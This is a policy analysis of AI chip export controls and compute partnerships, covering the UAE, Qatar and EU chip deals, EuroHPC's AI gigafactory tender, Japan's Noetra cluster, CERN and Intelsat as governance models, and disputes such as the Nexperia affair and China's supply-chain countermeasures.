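When Pax Silica began in December 2025, Heidlage and Kolluru told their consulting firm's clients in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* that they should expect members to benefit from advanced chips and some relief from export controls. But membership has brought no general exemption from the controls. Singapore, a founding member, is one of the five countries on the November list.

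The State Department's main effort to speed up hardware shipments is the cargo-checking system planned for Panama. It would record where chips and other AI goods came from and confirm that the companies handling them are trustworthy. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that other members could join if the trial succeeds. The system could shorten waits at the border and make diversion harder, but a buyer in Singapore would still need a licence before the shipment left.

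### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates got far better terms by bargaining than the basic quota offered. In May 2025 it agreed with Washington on the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and on importing 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times the number of H100s the Diffusion Framework had allowed each middle-tier country over three years. In return, the Emirates accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. Egan reports that a Saudi agreement that month included more than $80 billion of investment between American and Saudi companies, and that officials were still working out the details and security measures after the announcements.

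The first approvals were much smaller than the announced figures. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi. That is 7% of the yearly number announced for the Emirates alone. The authorisation allowed the companies to buy chips, but it does not show how many arrived.

Qatar reached its own agreement a year later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a deal for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. The national AI company, QAI, can buy 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets security requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor compliance. The department presents the deal as following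 a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. That is more than five times Qatar's annual output, so it is better to treat the figure as an ambition than as a payment for chips.

Qatar's limit is on the number of chips, while the Diffusion Framework limited computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP). If all 300,000 of Qatar's chips were B200s, they would provide about as much computing power as 680,000 H100s, and faster future models would provide more. A government trying to preserve a lead should prefer a limit in TPP, because a limit on the number of chips allows more computing power with each new generation.

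### The European commitment of August 2025

The EU made a much vaguer bargain. In a joint trade statement on 21 August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern". The United States would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place.

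$40 billion would buy a million chips at $40,000 each. A million B200s would provide as much compute as about 2.3 million H100s. That is more than double what the EU can have at most now if its share of world compute is below 5%, as MUFG estimates. But the commitment has no deadline or named buyer. The European Commission cannot order companies to buy Nvidia's chips, and American cloud companies with data centres in Ireland or Sweden might account for much of the total.

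| | United Arab Emirates | Qatar | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | November 2026 | August 2025 |
| Chips | 500,000 a year | Up to 300,000 through 2028 | At least $40 billion worth |
| Security terms | Removal of Huawei equipment, among other American conditions | Controls on physical and remote access, customer checks, BIS monitoring | A plan to align requirements with American ones |
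| Investment and trade | About $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years | Partnership of at least $1.2 trillion, including investment in the United States | $600 billion of company investment expected by 2028, within a wider tariff deal |
| What Washington controls | Licences | Licences | Little, since most EU buyers need no licence |

The last row explains much of the difference. Gulf buyers cannot get chips without American permission, so Washington can set conditions and check them before each shipment. After the Diffusion Framework ended, most European companies could order the chips they wanted, so the American promise to help added little. The Commission was mainly trying to limit American tariffs, and the chip purchases were one of several things it offered.

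The EU has tightened its export controls, but probably not because of the joint statement. The European Commission added certain advanced computing chips to the EU's export control list on 8 September 2025, only 18 days after the statement, and acted partly on commitments members had made within the Wassenaar Arrangement. A European company that buys Nvidia chips this year may have planned to do so anyway. Without a baseline or a way of counting purchases, neither side can show that the $40 billion has made any difference.

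### Whether exports lock partners in

Supporters of generous exports argue that each sale makes the next one more likely, because engineers who have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would have to rewrite them for a Huawei chip. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) warned that limiting exports to about 150 countries would reduce demand for American chips and give those countries a reason to build computing systems that don't use them.

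For now, a country that finds American conditions on AI chips too strict mostly has to accept them or wait. In 2024, American officials considered whether buyers could turn to China instead and found no evidence that it could export large numbers of AI chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre outside China with its own advanced chips, and it still produces only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia. Washington can therefore ask for a lot in return for chips, though it will be able to ask for less once China has chips to spare.

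Lock-in is also weaker for AI models than for chips, because models are far easier to change. An American server can run a Chinese open-weight model. The Exports Program keeps Chinese models out of its packages, but a buyer may be able to install one later. A country could spend billions on Nvidia chips and still build its public services on Chinese AI.

Opponents of large chip exports worry that these sales move computing power, and the influence that comes with it, out of the United States. The quantities so far do not justify much alarm. If the Emirates imported 500,000 B200s a year, they would gain the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. At the recent growth rate, the world would add the equivalent of about 39 million H100s in that year, so the Emirates would receive about 3% of the new supply.

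Concentrating chips in one place is a better reason for concern, because a single five-gigawatt campus could train frontier models, which the same chips spread over 50 countries could not easily do. Egan therefore recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while exporting smaller amounts of compute widely. She supports the Gulf partnerships only if safeguards stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute.

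Once the chips are running, the host government controls the land, the electricity supply and the police. The Diffusion Framework therefore required operators to plan against seizure. Washington still controls the supply of newer chips, which a data centre will need within a few years to stay competitive. That gives a host a strong reason to keep its promises, as long as nobody else can sell it comparable chips. Host governments also have some influence over Washington. American companies that depend on Gulf electricity and capital will not want their government to quarrel with Gulf rulers, and may lobby against enforcing the security terms strictly.

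Who operates the chips affects both Washington's control and the partner's independence. An American company in Doha is subject to American law, and BIS can demand its customer records without asking the Qatari government. But a partner that hosts such a data centre gets little of the independence it wanted. Analysts at China's Fudan University warn that local infrastructure could become a kind of American enclave, and many European officials have the same worry about American cloud companies. Letting a national company own the chips creates more goodwill but leaves Washington with less control. Qatar's agreement divides the chips two to one in favour of American operators, which gives other governments a published ratio to bargain over.

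## Building and sharing compute among partners

Partners can pay for some AI compute together so that not all of their supply depends on American sales policy or American cloud companies. Middle powers have the most reason to do this, but they have to agree on who pays, which country hosts the site, who may use it and who could turn it off in a dispute.

### Five ways to provide compute together

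| Form | Who pays | Who hosts | Who gets time | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned facility | Members, by an agreed formula | Usually one member | Members, often in proportion to payment | The governing board in law, the host in practice |
| Network of national machines | Each host, sometimes with a common subsidy | Every member with a machine | Users from all members, under shared rules | Each host, but only its own machine |
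| Joint purchasing | Members, through one large order | Each buyer, or the company selling the time | Each buyer, up to what it paid for | Whoever operates the machines |
| Reserved capacity in private clouds | Members, through a fee | The cloud company, possibly abroad | Members, up to the reserved amount | The company, or a government that can give it orders |
| Common strategic stock | Members | Whoever stores the chips | Members hit by a shortage | The state where the chips are stored |

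A network is the easiest of these to agree on, because every host country gets a facility. But it spreads the chips across many sites, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in one place or at sites joined by very fast links. Reserved capacity is the quickest to set up, since the data centres already exist. But a government can order the company providing it to cut off foreign users, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

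Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy and store advanced AI chips. The obvious precedent is oil, since members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. But chips, unlike oil, are not used up, so a country that loses its chip imports can keep using the ones it has. A reserve would mainly let it replace failed chips and add some capacity, and the stored chips would lose value as better ones came out. By Nvidia's published figures, its new Rubin chip does almost four times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the B200, which reached customers less than two years earlier. Members would do better to use the chips instead of storing them, and agree in advance who gives up computing time in an emergency.

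### EuroHPC's supercomputers and AI factories

The largest working example of partners building and sharing compute is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of slides for prospective bidders. Three EU programmes give it €4.1 billion, and national governments match that amount.

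EuroHPC pays up to half of the purchase and running costs of its most powerful supercomputers and owns the machines. The host country, or a group of countries, pays the rest, and each side gets computing time in proportion to its payment. This arrangement helps smaller states. EuroHPC paid half the cost of LUMI, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, and Finland and about ten other countries shared the other half. Belgian and Czech researchers can therefore use their countries' shares of a machine that neither country would have built alone.

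EuroHPC has also set up 19 AI factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion. An AI factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help people use it. Thirteen "antennas" connect users elsewhere to the factories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes free, customised support for start-ups and small companies. This support is useful to a company adapting an existing model, but the machines are small by frontier standards. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

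### The gigafactory tender

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to build up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides them into two sizes:

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
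| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money per site at opening | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site for expansion, not yet secured | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU can pay for at most 17% of a site's computing equipment, and national governments must contribute at least as much as the EU does. EuroHPC expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, so companies have to raise most of the money.

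The EU and participating states will buy computing time for five years, starting when a site passes a technical audit. Unlike with its supercomputers, EuroHPC will not own any of the equipment. This protects taxpayers if a site never opens, but leaves them without a machine when the five years end.

The public share of computing time may be small. At a large site, the EU and the host state would together spend at least €400 million on the first phase, or €80 million a year. If an hour on one H100-equivalent costs €2, that would buy 40 million hours a year, equal to about 4,600 H100s running continuously, or 11% of the site's minimum capacity. Training a big model requires one large, undivided block of chips, but the operator only has to make its best efforts to give a public user one. Public offices and small companies will receive much of the public time as ready-to-use AI services.

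The tender requires that an EU-controlled company lead each project, that staff inside the EU run the critical systems, and that the site's own data be out of reach of foreign law. Representatives of the Commission and the paying states will sit on a Public Governance Body, whose approval is needed for changes of ownership and any sensitive access by foreign users.

However, large American cloud companies may rent capacity as "anchor customers" and run their part under few of these conditions, though the screening of users still applies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable will probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. In response, the EU requires bidders to show how they will bring in more European customers over time. This will work only if European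 demand grows quickly and is of a kind that needs sites of this size.

### Why the public money shrank

In February 2025, the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The gigafactory tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from the EU. Brookings concludes that the public commitment has fallen. The €20 billion and €10 billion figures are not quite comparable, because the first was an ambition and the Commission now hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. But bidders can count on far less than either figure, with €1 billion from the EU and at least as much from national governments.

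The main reason is the EU's budget cycle. The present budget ends in 2027, and the tender legally commits only money from that budget. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which all member states have to approve. The EU is also due to start repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028. EuroHPC chose to act as a customer and leave construction to industry. This reduced the need for public capital, but it also means bidders have to borrow against mostly uncertain revenue.

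National budgets have caused delays too. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often file large bids in the last few days. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the deadline for large sites was further extended to 30 December to give bidders more time. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their share, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

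### Noetra and agreements between middle powers

Japan plans to build one large cluster instead of seven. Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, has 44 investors and will develop AI models for robots and factories. It expects to begin building its cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in April 2027 and to start operating it in June 2028.

According to Nvidia's published speeds, a Rubin does 8-bit arithmetic almost nine times as fast as an H100. Noetra's cluster would therefore provide about 243,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 220,000 that all seven gigafactories together must have when they open.

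Japan has also committed more money at the start. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* (2026) reports about $2.4 billion of public funding in the first year and up to $6.1 billion over five years for the whole research programme. After two years, the government will review the project annually and could stop funding it. Noetra plans to release its models in stages and to share their trained parameters widely with Japanese developers.

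Noetra is a national project, although Brookings wants other middle powers to join it. Cross-border agreements are newer and less definite. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Canada said in October 2026 it would join EuroHPC. EuroHPC intends the factories and gigafactories to serve users resident in its participating states, so full membership could give Canadian companies access to both. But Canada could not host a gigafactory, because the sites have to be in the EU. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) describes a separate AI alliance between the two countries.

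TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) presents the EuroHPC agreement as independent of Washington, which is true of its membership rules but not of its hardware, since JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips.

The United States could be a customer for shared compute as well as a supplier. Egan recommends treating Australia and Britain as trusted partners in frontier AI, partly because American developers are short of power and sites at home. Those two countries could then bargain with land and electricity, as the Gulf states have.

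### A budget for 100,000 chips

Suppose several partners want a cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so the partners need 1,389 racks. Tom's Hardware gives a current price of $5–7 million per rack. Noetra's cluster will draw 140 megawatts, or 5.1 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 510 megawatts, half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A common rule of thumb is that the building, power supply and cooling cost $10–15 million per megawatt.

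| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1,389 racks | $6.9–9.7 billion |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $5.1–7.6 billion |
| Total to build | $12–17 billion |
| Electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour | About $0.4 billion a year |

The total leaves out land, staff, storage and the network between racks, so the real cost would be higher.

The €2 billion of public money firmly committed to the gigafactories is about $2.3 billion, less than a fifth of the $12–17 billion cost of this one cluster. The full €10 billion would fall just short of the lower estimate. If private investors contribute everything the Commission hopes for, the resulting €30 billion would pay for two or three such clusters. Brookings expects the five largest American cloud companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, which amounts to $12–17 billion every six to nine days.

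The tender's chip minimums are already out of date. A large gigafactory must eventually have 100,000 H100-equivalents, but about 11,300 Rubins would provide that, in racks costing around $1 billion at the same prices. The required 150 megawatts could power 29,000 Rubins, or about 260,000 H100-equivalents. The 17% limit gives bidders a reason to build more than the minimum, because a site with only $1 billion of equipment could get about €150 million from the EU instead of the advertised €1 billion.

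### CERN as a model

When Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactory plan in February 2025, she compared it to "a CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have run together since 1954. Others, including the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, have used the phrase for a public laboratory with its own researchers and compute. The think tank has published a blueprint for one.

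Each CERN member has one vote in the governing council, whatever it pays. Contributions follow national income, so Germany pays the most, about a fifth of the total. The United States has never been a member and has no vote.

CERN also tries to return money to its members through contracts. The lowest acceptable bid normally wins. But if companies in a member state have received too little work, a bidder from that state whose price is within 20% of the lowest can win by matching the lowest price. This gives governments a benefit they can show voters without making CERN pay more.

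The gigafactories have little in common with CERN. Private companies will own them, most of their computing time will go to paying customers, and the sites will be in several countries. A real CERN for AI would face problems that CERN does not. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Members of an AI laboratory would want to use its best models in their own armed forces and companies, and publishing a dangerous model would be reckless. They would have to agree on who may use the results, a question CERN's founders avoided by making the results available to everyone.

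Cost is another difference. Physicists still use CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN approved in 1994 and first ran in 2008. If partners replaced the racks in the 100,000-chip cluster every five years, they would spend $1.4–1.9 billion a year on racks alone, about as much as CERN's whole annual budget. CERN's members also build much of their own equipment, while a European AI laboratory would buy its most important parts from an American company.

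### Intelsat as a model

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, was a commercial venture between a dominant state and its partners. Members invested in the system, shared the revenue and had votes in proportion to their investment. The United States took part through a private company, Comsat, which began with 61% and also managed the system. Under the founding agreement, new members could not reduce Comsat's share below 50.6%. Important decisions needed votes exceeding the largest member's by 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could block any decision but needed some support from other members to pass important ones.

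The other members accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, each member invested in proportion to its use of the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. Comsat later lost its role as manager. Intelsat awarded contracts on price, quality and delivery time and did not guarantee each member a share of the work. American companies won most of the early contracts.

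*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, applies this history to a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that Intelsat is a closer precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project because such AI would be mainly commercial, and that both the United States and its allies did better under Intelsat than they would have if Washington had acted alone. Weighted votes are an attraction of the Intelsat model, because no American government would put its leading AI project under a council where it had one vote among twenty. It might, however, accept a majority share that declined on agreed terms.

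The United States needed partners more in 1964 than it does now. A satellite link to France was useless without a French ground station, and each new member made the system more valuable to the rest, whereas an American data centre works just as well if France has none. Washington had also given Comsat a special legal position in international satellite communications, so one company could represent the country. Today several American companies compete at the frontier of AI, and they would have to give up customers, secrets or both to a joint project. Allies have things to offer in return, including chipmaking equipment, memory, electricity and sites, but they already sell most of it to American companies without getting a vote.

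Intelsat also shows that partners may build an alternative when the dominant member uses its control of a chokepoint to limit competition. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed American rockets to launch their own communications satellites, called Symphonie. The United States agreed to launch them only if the satellites did not compete commercially with Intelsat. The dispute strengthened the case in Europe for the Ariane rocket, which later won a large share of the world's commercial launches. A compute partnership that ran on American chips would give the United States similar power, and partners would find it much harder to build a rival to Nvidia than Europe found it to build Ariane.

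Brookings prefers Airbus as a precedent. The European aircraft maker had capital, a company responsible for delivery and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had none of these and spent years on standards without producing a competitor to American cloud companies. For a middle-power project, Brookings proposes that members get access in proportion to what they contribute, and that a supermajority approve major allocations so that no single member can block them. Contributions could include energy, data or purchasing commitments, which would help a country with cheap electricity but little capital.

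### Hosting, foreign chips and delay

Much of the gigafactory plan's design reflects competition over where to put the sites. Under EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, a government's pledge applies only to a site on its own territory and lapses if EuroHPC chooses no site there. Eighteen states have joined the purchase, but the plan includes at most seven sites. If a project has full-sized sites in two countries, they split the EU's money equally.

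This makes it easier for finance ministers to sign but produces a weaker system. The seven gigafactories must eventually have 600,000 H100-equivalents between them. A single site of about 350 megawatts could provide that with Rubin chips, and it would be far better for training a frontier model. The other governments would then have to pay for a facility in another country, as CERN's members do. They might agree if the contract guaranteed them computing time and gave their companies a fair chance at the construction work.

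Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the sites' most important parts will be American, wherever the sites are. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get chips. These letters may help with a shortage, but they cannot bind the US government. The tender requires the sites' data and operations to be protected from foreign law, but no European contract can give future chip deliveries the same protection. Washington could influence a running gigafactory without switching it off, by refusing a licence for the chips needed to expand it or by restricting software updates and repairs. The tender encourages bidders to consider European chips for the second phase, but only if they are competitive.

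Slow procurement makes this dependence more expensive. Winning bidders will have up to 18 months after signing to open their sites, so a contract signed in spring 2027 might not produce a working site until autumn 2028, when Rubin will be about two years old. Noetra faces the same problem because it has already announced which chip it will install in 2028.

The gigafactory contracts provide only limited protection against falling prices, because they only cap the expansion's price per unit of computing performance at the price in the original bid. If market prices fall by 30% a year, a fair price after three years would be about a third of the original. Partners should tie the price to the market and wait until shortly before delivery to choose the chip. They can also rent computing capacity while they build, as Noetra is doing from Japanese providers until its own cluster opens.

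## Keeping partners in when costs and interests differ

Partners can agree on control lists, change their laws and share data centres, and still disagree over money. Stopping sales to China costs some of them far more than others, and whoever keeps selling gains by backfilling, or taking over the sales that others give up.

### Two suppliers and one buyer

Suppose that companies in two states, A and B, make the same chipmaking tool and sell it to a third state, C. If both keep selling, each earns €4 billion a year (all figures here are illustrative). If only one sells, it earns €6 billion, because it wins half of the other's sales. C can make advanced chips with tools from either supplier, so A and B can prevent this only if both stop selling. Each government values preventing it at €5 billion a year.

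| | B stops | B keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A keeps selling | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both governments would rather both stop (5 each) than both sell (4 each). But once A has stopped, B gets 6 if it backfills and 5 if it keeps its word. A faces the same temptation. Unless something holds them to the agreement, both go back to selling.

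The outcome changes with the value they place on denial:

| Value of denial to each government | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | Both prefer to keep selling, so they have nothing to agree on |
| Between 4 and 6 | Both gain from an agreement, but each gains more by breaking it |
| Above 6 | Each will stop if it is confident that the other will too |

When denial is worth 5, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough to keep a government from breaking the agreement. Persuading a government to stop selling before its partners do takes an incentive worth more than 4, because it gives up all its sales and gets no denial in return. Partners therefore do better to stop on the same day, which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands failed to do in 2022 and 2023.

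The prospect of future cooperation can replace a penalty. If B cheats, it gains 1 this year, but A then resumes its own sales and B gets 4 instead of 5 in every later year. With these numbers, B comes out ahead by cheating only if it thinks the agreement has less than a 50% chance of lasting from one year to the next. B's doubts about whether A will stick to its policy can therefore break an agreement that benefits both.

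In practice, partners value denial differently. Suppose it is worth 9 to A and 2 to B. If A stops selling, B gets 6 by selling and 2 by stopping, so B needs a payment of at least 4 to join. A gains 5 if both stop instead of both selling, so it can pay B 4.5 and both come out ahead. A could instead threaten B with a penalty of more than 4 and pay nothing. But B would then end up with 2, half of what it earned when both sold, and would have a strong reason to escape A's influence.

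Retaliation by C can make the bargain impossible. If it costs B more than 1, B needs a payment of more than 5, and A would rather let everyone sell. The example also leaves out C's own toolmakers. If they improve quickly, A and B will lose both the sales and the benefit of denial.

### What companies earn in China

In DUV lithography the Netherlands and Japan resemble A and B, since ASML competes mainly with Canon and Nikon. Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales in 2025 range from 27% to 42% because they use different definitions and periods. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives 29.1% of total net sales, down from 36.1% in 2024. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives 33%, down from 41%, for machines alone, excluding servicing and upgrades. The Edge Singapore gives 42% for machines in the third quarter, up from 27% in the second. Caixin Global (2026) compares 36% for 2024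 with 33% for 2025, apparently mixing the two definitions, which makes the fall look less than half as large as it was. CSIS gives 27% for the whole of 2025, which fits neither definition.

The other main toolmakers and memory companies also sell a lot to China, although their figures cover different periods:

| Company | Period | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2025 | Just over 40% |
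| Lam Research | Quarter to September 2026 | 35% |
| KLA | Year to June 2025 | About a third |
| Applied Materials | Year to October 2025 | 30% |
| Samsung (parent company only) | 2024 | About 30% |
| ASML | 2025 | 29.1% |
| SK Hynix | 2024 | About a quarter |

China's share of Lam's revenue varies enough that a single quarter can mislead. It fell from 43% in September 2025 to 26% in June 2026, then recovered to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix are also exposed as manufacturers, because both make memory chips in China. According to CSIS, they depend on one-year waivers to bring foreign DUV machines into those factories.

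ASML's 29.1% was worth about €9.5 billion. Machines accounted for about €8.1 billion, leaving about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades. This split helps explain why estimates of what ASML could lose under the MATCH Act vary so much. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) contrasts the usual figure of $1–1.5 billion, which covers only servicing, with up to $9 billion if ASML lost all its Chinese sales.

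Lost sales overstate the damage when a company has more orders than it can fill. ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and demand was outrunning its plan to expand capacity by 30% in 2027 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). Tokyo Electron expects its operating profit to rise by 87% (Reuters, *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns*, 2026). Losing Chinese customers would hurt both companies less now than in a slump.

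Toolmakers cannot simply sell the same machines elsewhere. ASML reported that Chinese demand for DUV machines in 2025 was stronger than it had expected, while the market for mainstream chips outside China remained weak. TSMC is short of EUV capacity, and the older DUV machines that SMIC cannot buy do little to help. The AI boom may also end long before the export controls are lifted.

### The Nexperia affair

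Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips, many of them for cars, and packages most of them in Dongguan, in southern China. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, was on the American Entity List, but Nexperia was not. At the end of September 2025, BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on a listed company to any company it owned at least half of, including Nexperia.

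The Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions almost immediately, and an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The government said it feared he was moving technology and production out of Europe. CSIS attributes the intervention partly to American pressure connected with the rule, and both explanations could be true. Beijing treated the intervention as hostile and blocked exports of Nexperia's finished chips from China.

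These chips usually cost a few cents each, but carmakers cannot finish cars without them, and Honda had to halt production in Mexico. In late October, after talks between Trump and Xi, Beijing agreed to let exports resume, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). In November the United States suspended the affiliates rule after about six weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

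The fight over the company has continued in court:

- By September 2026 a Dongguan court had frozen assets of Nexperia and a related company worth 2.14 billion yuan, about $330 million, and Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).
- In November Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China, as reported by Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.
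- The same month, the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the order has no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to divide the company, though Wingtech claims they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The main warning for other partners is that China could cause this damage without advanced technology, because it controlled a cheap packaging step that nobody had thought worth protecting.

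### Minerals and a truce between two

China has used its hold on mineral supplies to restrict exports in stages, often soon after other countries imposed export controls. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rule on chipmaking equipment, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, would require licences. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its chip controls, China stopped approving exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite.

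In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country. That October it claimed authority over some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths. The Edge Singapore reported that the Dutch company ASML was preparing for disruption, although the main dispute was between the United States and China.

The United States and China suspended many of these measures for a year in November 2025. A year later they extended several suspensions, but only by about two months. The affiliates rule will return after 10 January 2027 unless the United States extends its suspension again, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's ban on mineral exports will return after 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part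 of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes to the latest round of talks with Washington.

These Chinese concessions cover the United States, so a Dutch or Japanese factory that needs gallium still has to apply for a Chinese licence.

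### Who suffered and who helped

The costs of the Nexperia affair fell on the Netherlands, European carmakers and a Japanese company's factories in Mexico. The most useful help came from Washington, since Beijing let the exports resume after talks with Trump. But Trump did not have to consult the Dutch about the terms, and an American rule had helped cause the crisis.

Japan's partners offered only statements of concern when China sanctioned Japanese companies in February 2026. No partner can be sure that the others would do more for it, which weakens the case for being the first to adopt a new export control.

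### China's supply-chain regulations of April 2026

In April 2026 China issued its Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, which took effect immediately. CSIS explains that they combine powers Beijing already had under separate laws, including export controls and measures against foreign sanctions. Officials can now treat a foreign company's decision to cut off a Chinese customer as a threat to supply-chain security and choose from a range of responses.

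IO+ reports that decrees China adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain machines for SMIC and an American law forbids it to continue. If ASML stops, it may face penalties in China, where it has staff, property and unpaid invoices. If it continues, it may lose access to American parts. ASML's annual report had already warned investors that Chinese countermeasures could create conflicting regulations and legal liabilities.

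The decrees affect partners even before China penalises anyone, because companies will lobby their governments against any control that would put them in this position.

### Whether partners can rely on the United States

Partners have to guess whether Washington will keep a control in place after they have borne its costs. The affiliates rule is a poor precedent, because the United States adopted it as a security measure and then suspended it as part of a trade truce. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) also links the latest extension of that suspension to the truce. BIS issued the extension without seeking comments and postponed considering those it had already received on the rule. A European company with a Chinese owner cannot know whether American restrictions will apply to it in February.

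Washington negotiates with Beijing bilaterally, and the eighth round of talks took place in New York and Washington in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). A Japanese minister can ask Tokyo Electron to give up sales and then learn that Washington has eased one of its own controls, as it did with Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. Dutch critics also object that American companies keep getting exemptions, IO+ reports.

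Disputes outside technology also affect trust. The United States has put tariffs on imports from most of its partners, and in April 2025 it began an investigation that could lead to tariffs on chipmaking equipment. ASML warns that tariffs raise its costs and the price of its machines. They would also raise the cost of building the chip factories that Washington wants in the United States.

President Trump's threats to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, did more damage to these partnerships. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him, including the Netherlands and Germany, which are both essential to EUV lithography. He dropped the tariff threat within days. CSIS argues that threats against a NATO ally have made it politically harder for partners to change their laws at Washington's request. It adds that Europeans may fear losing weapons or intelligence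 if they refuse.

Staff losses at BIS also make everyday cooperation harder. When a Dutch licensing officer wants to know how the United States would treat a borderline machine, the official who negotiated the original understanding may have left.

### The model-access directive of June 2026

In June 2026, Washington showed that it could interrupt partners' access to AI itself. It ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, everyone lost access.

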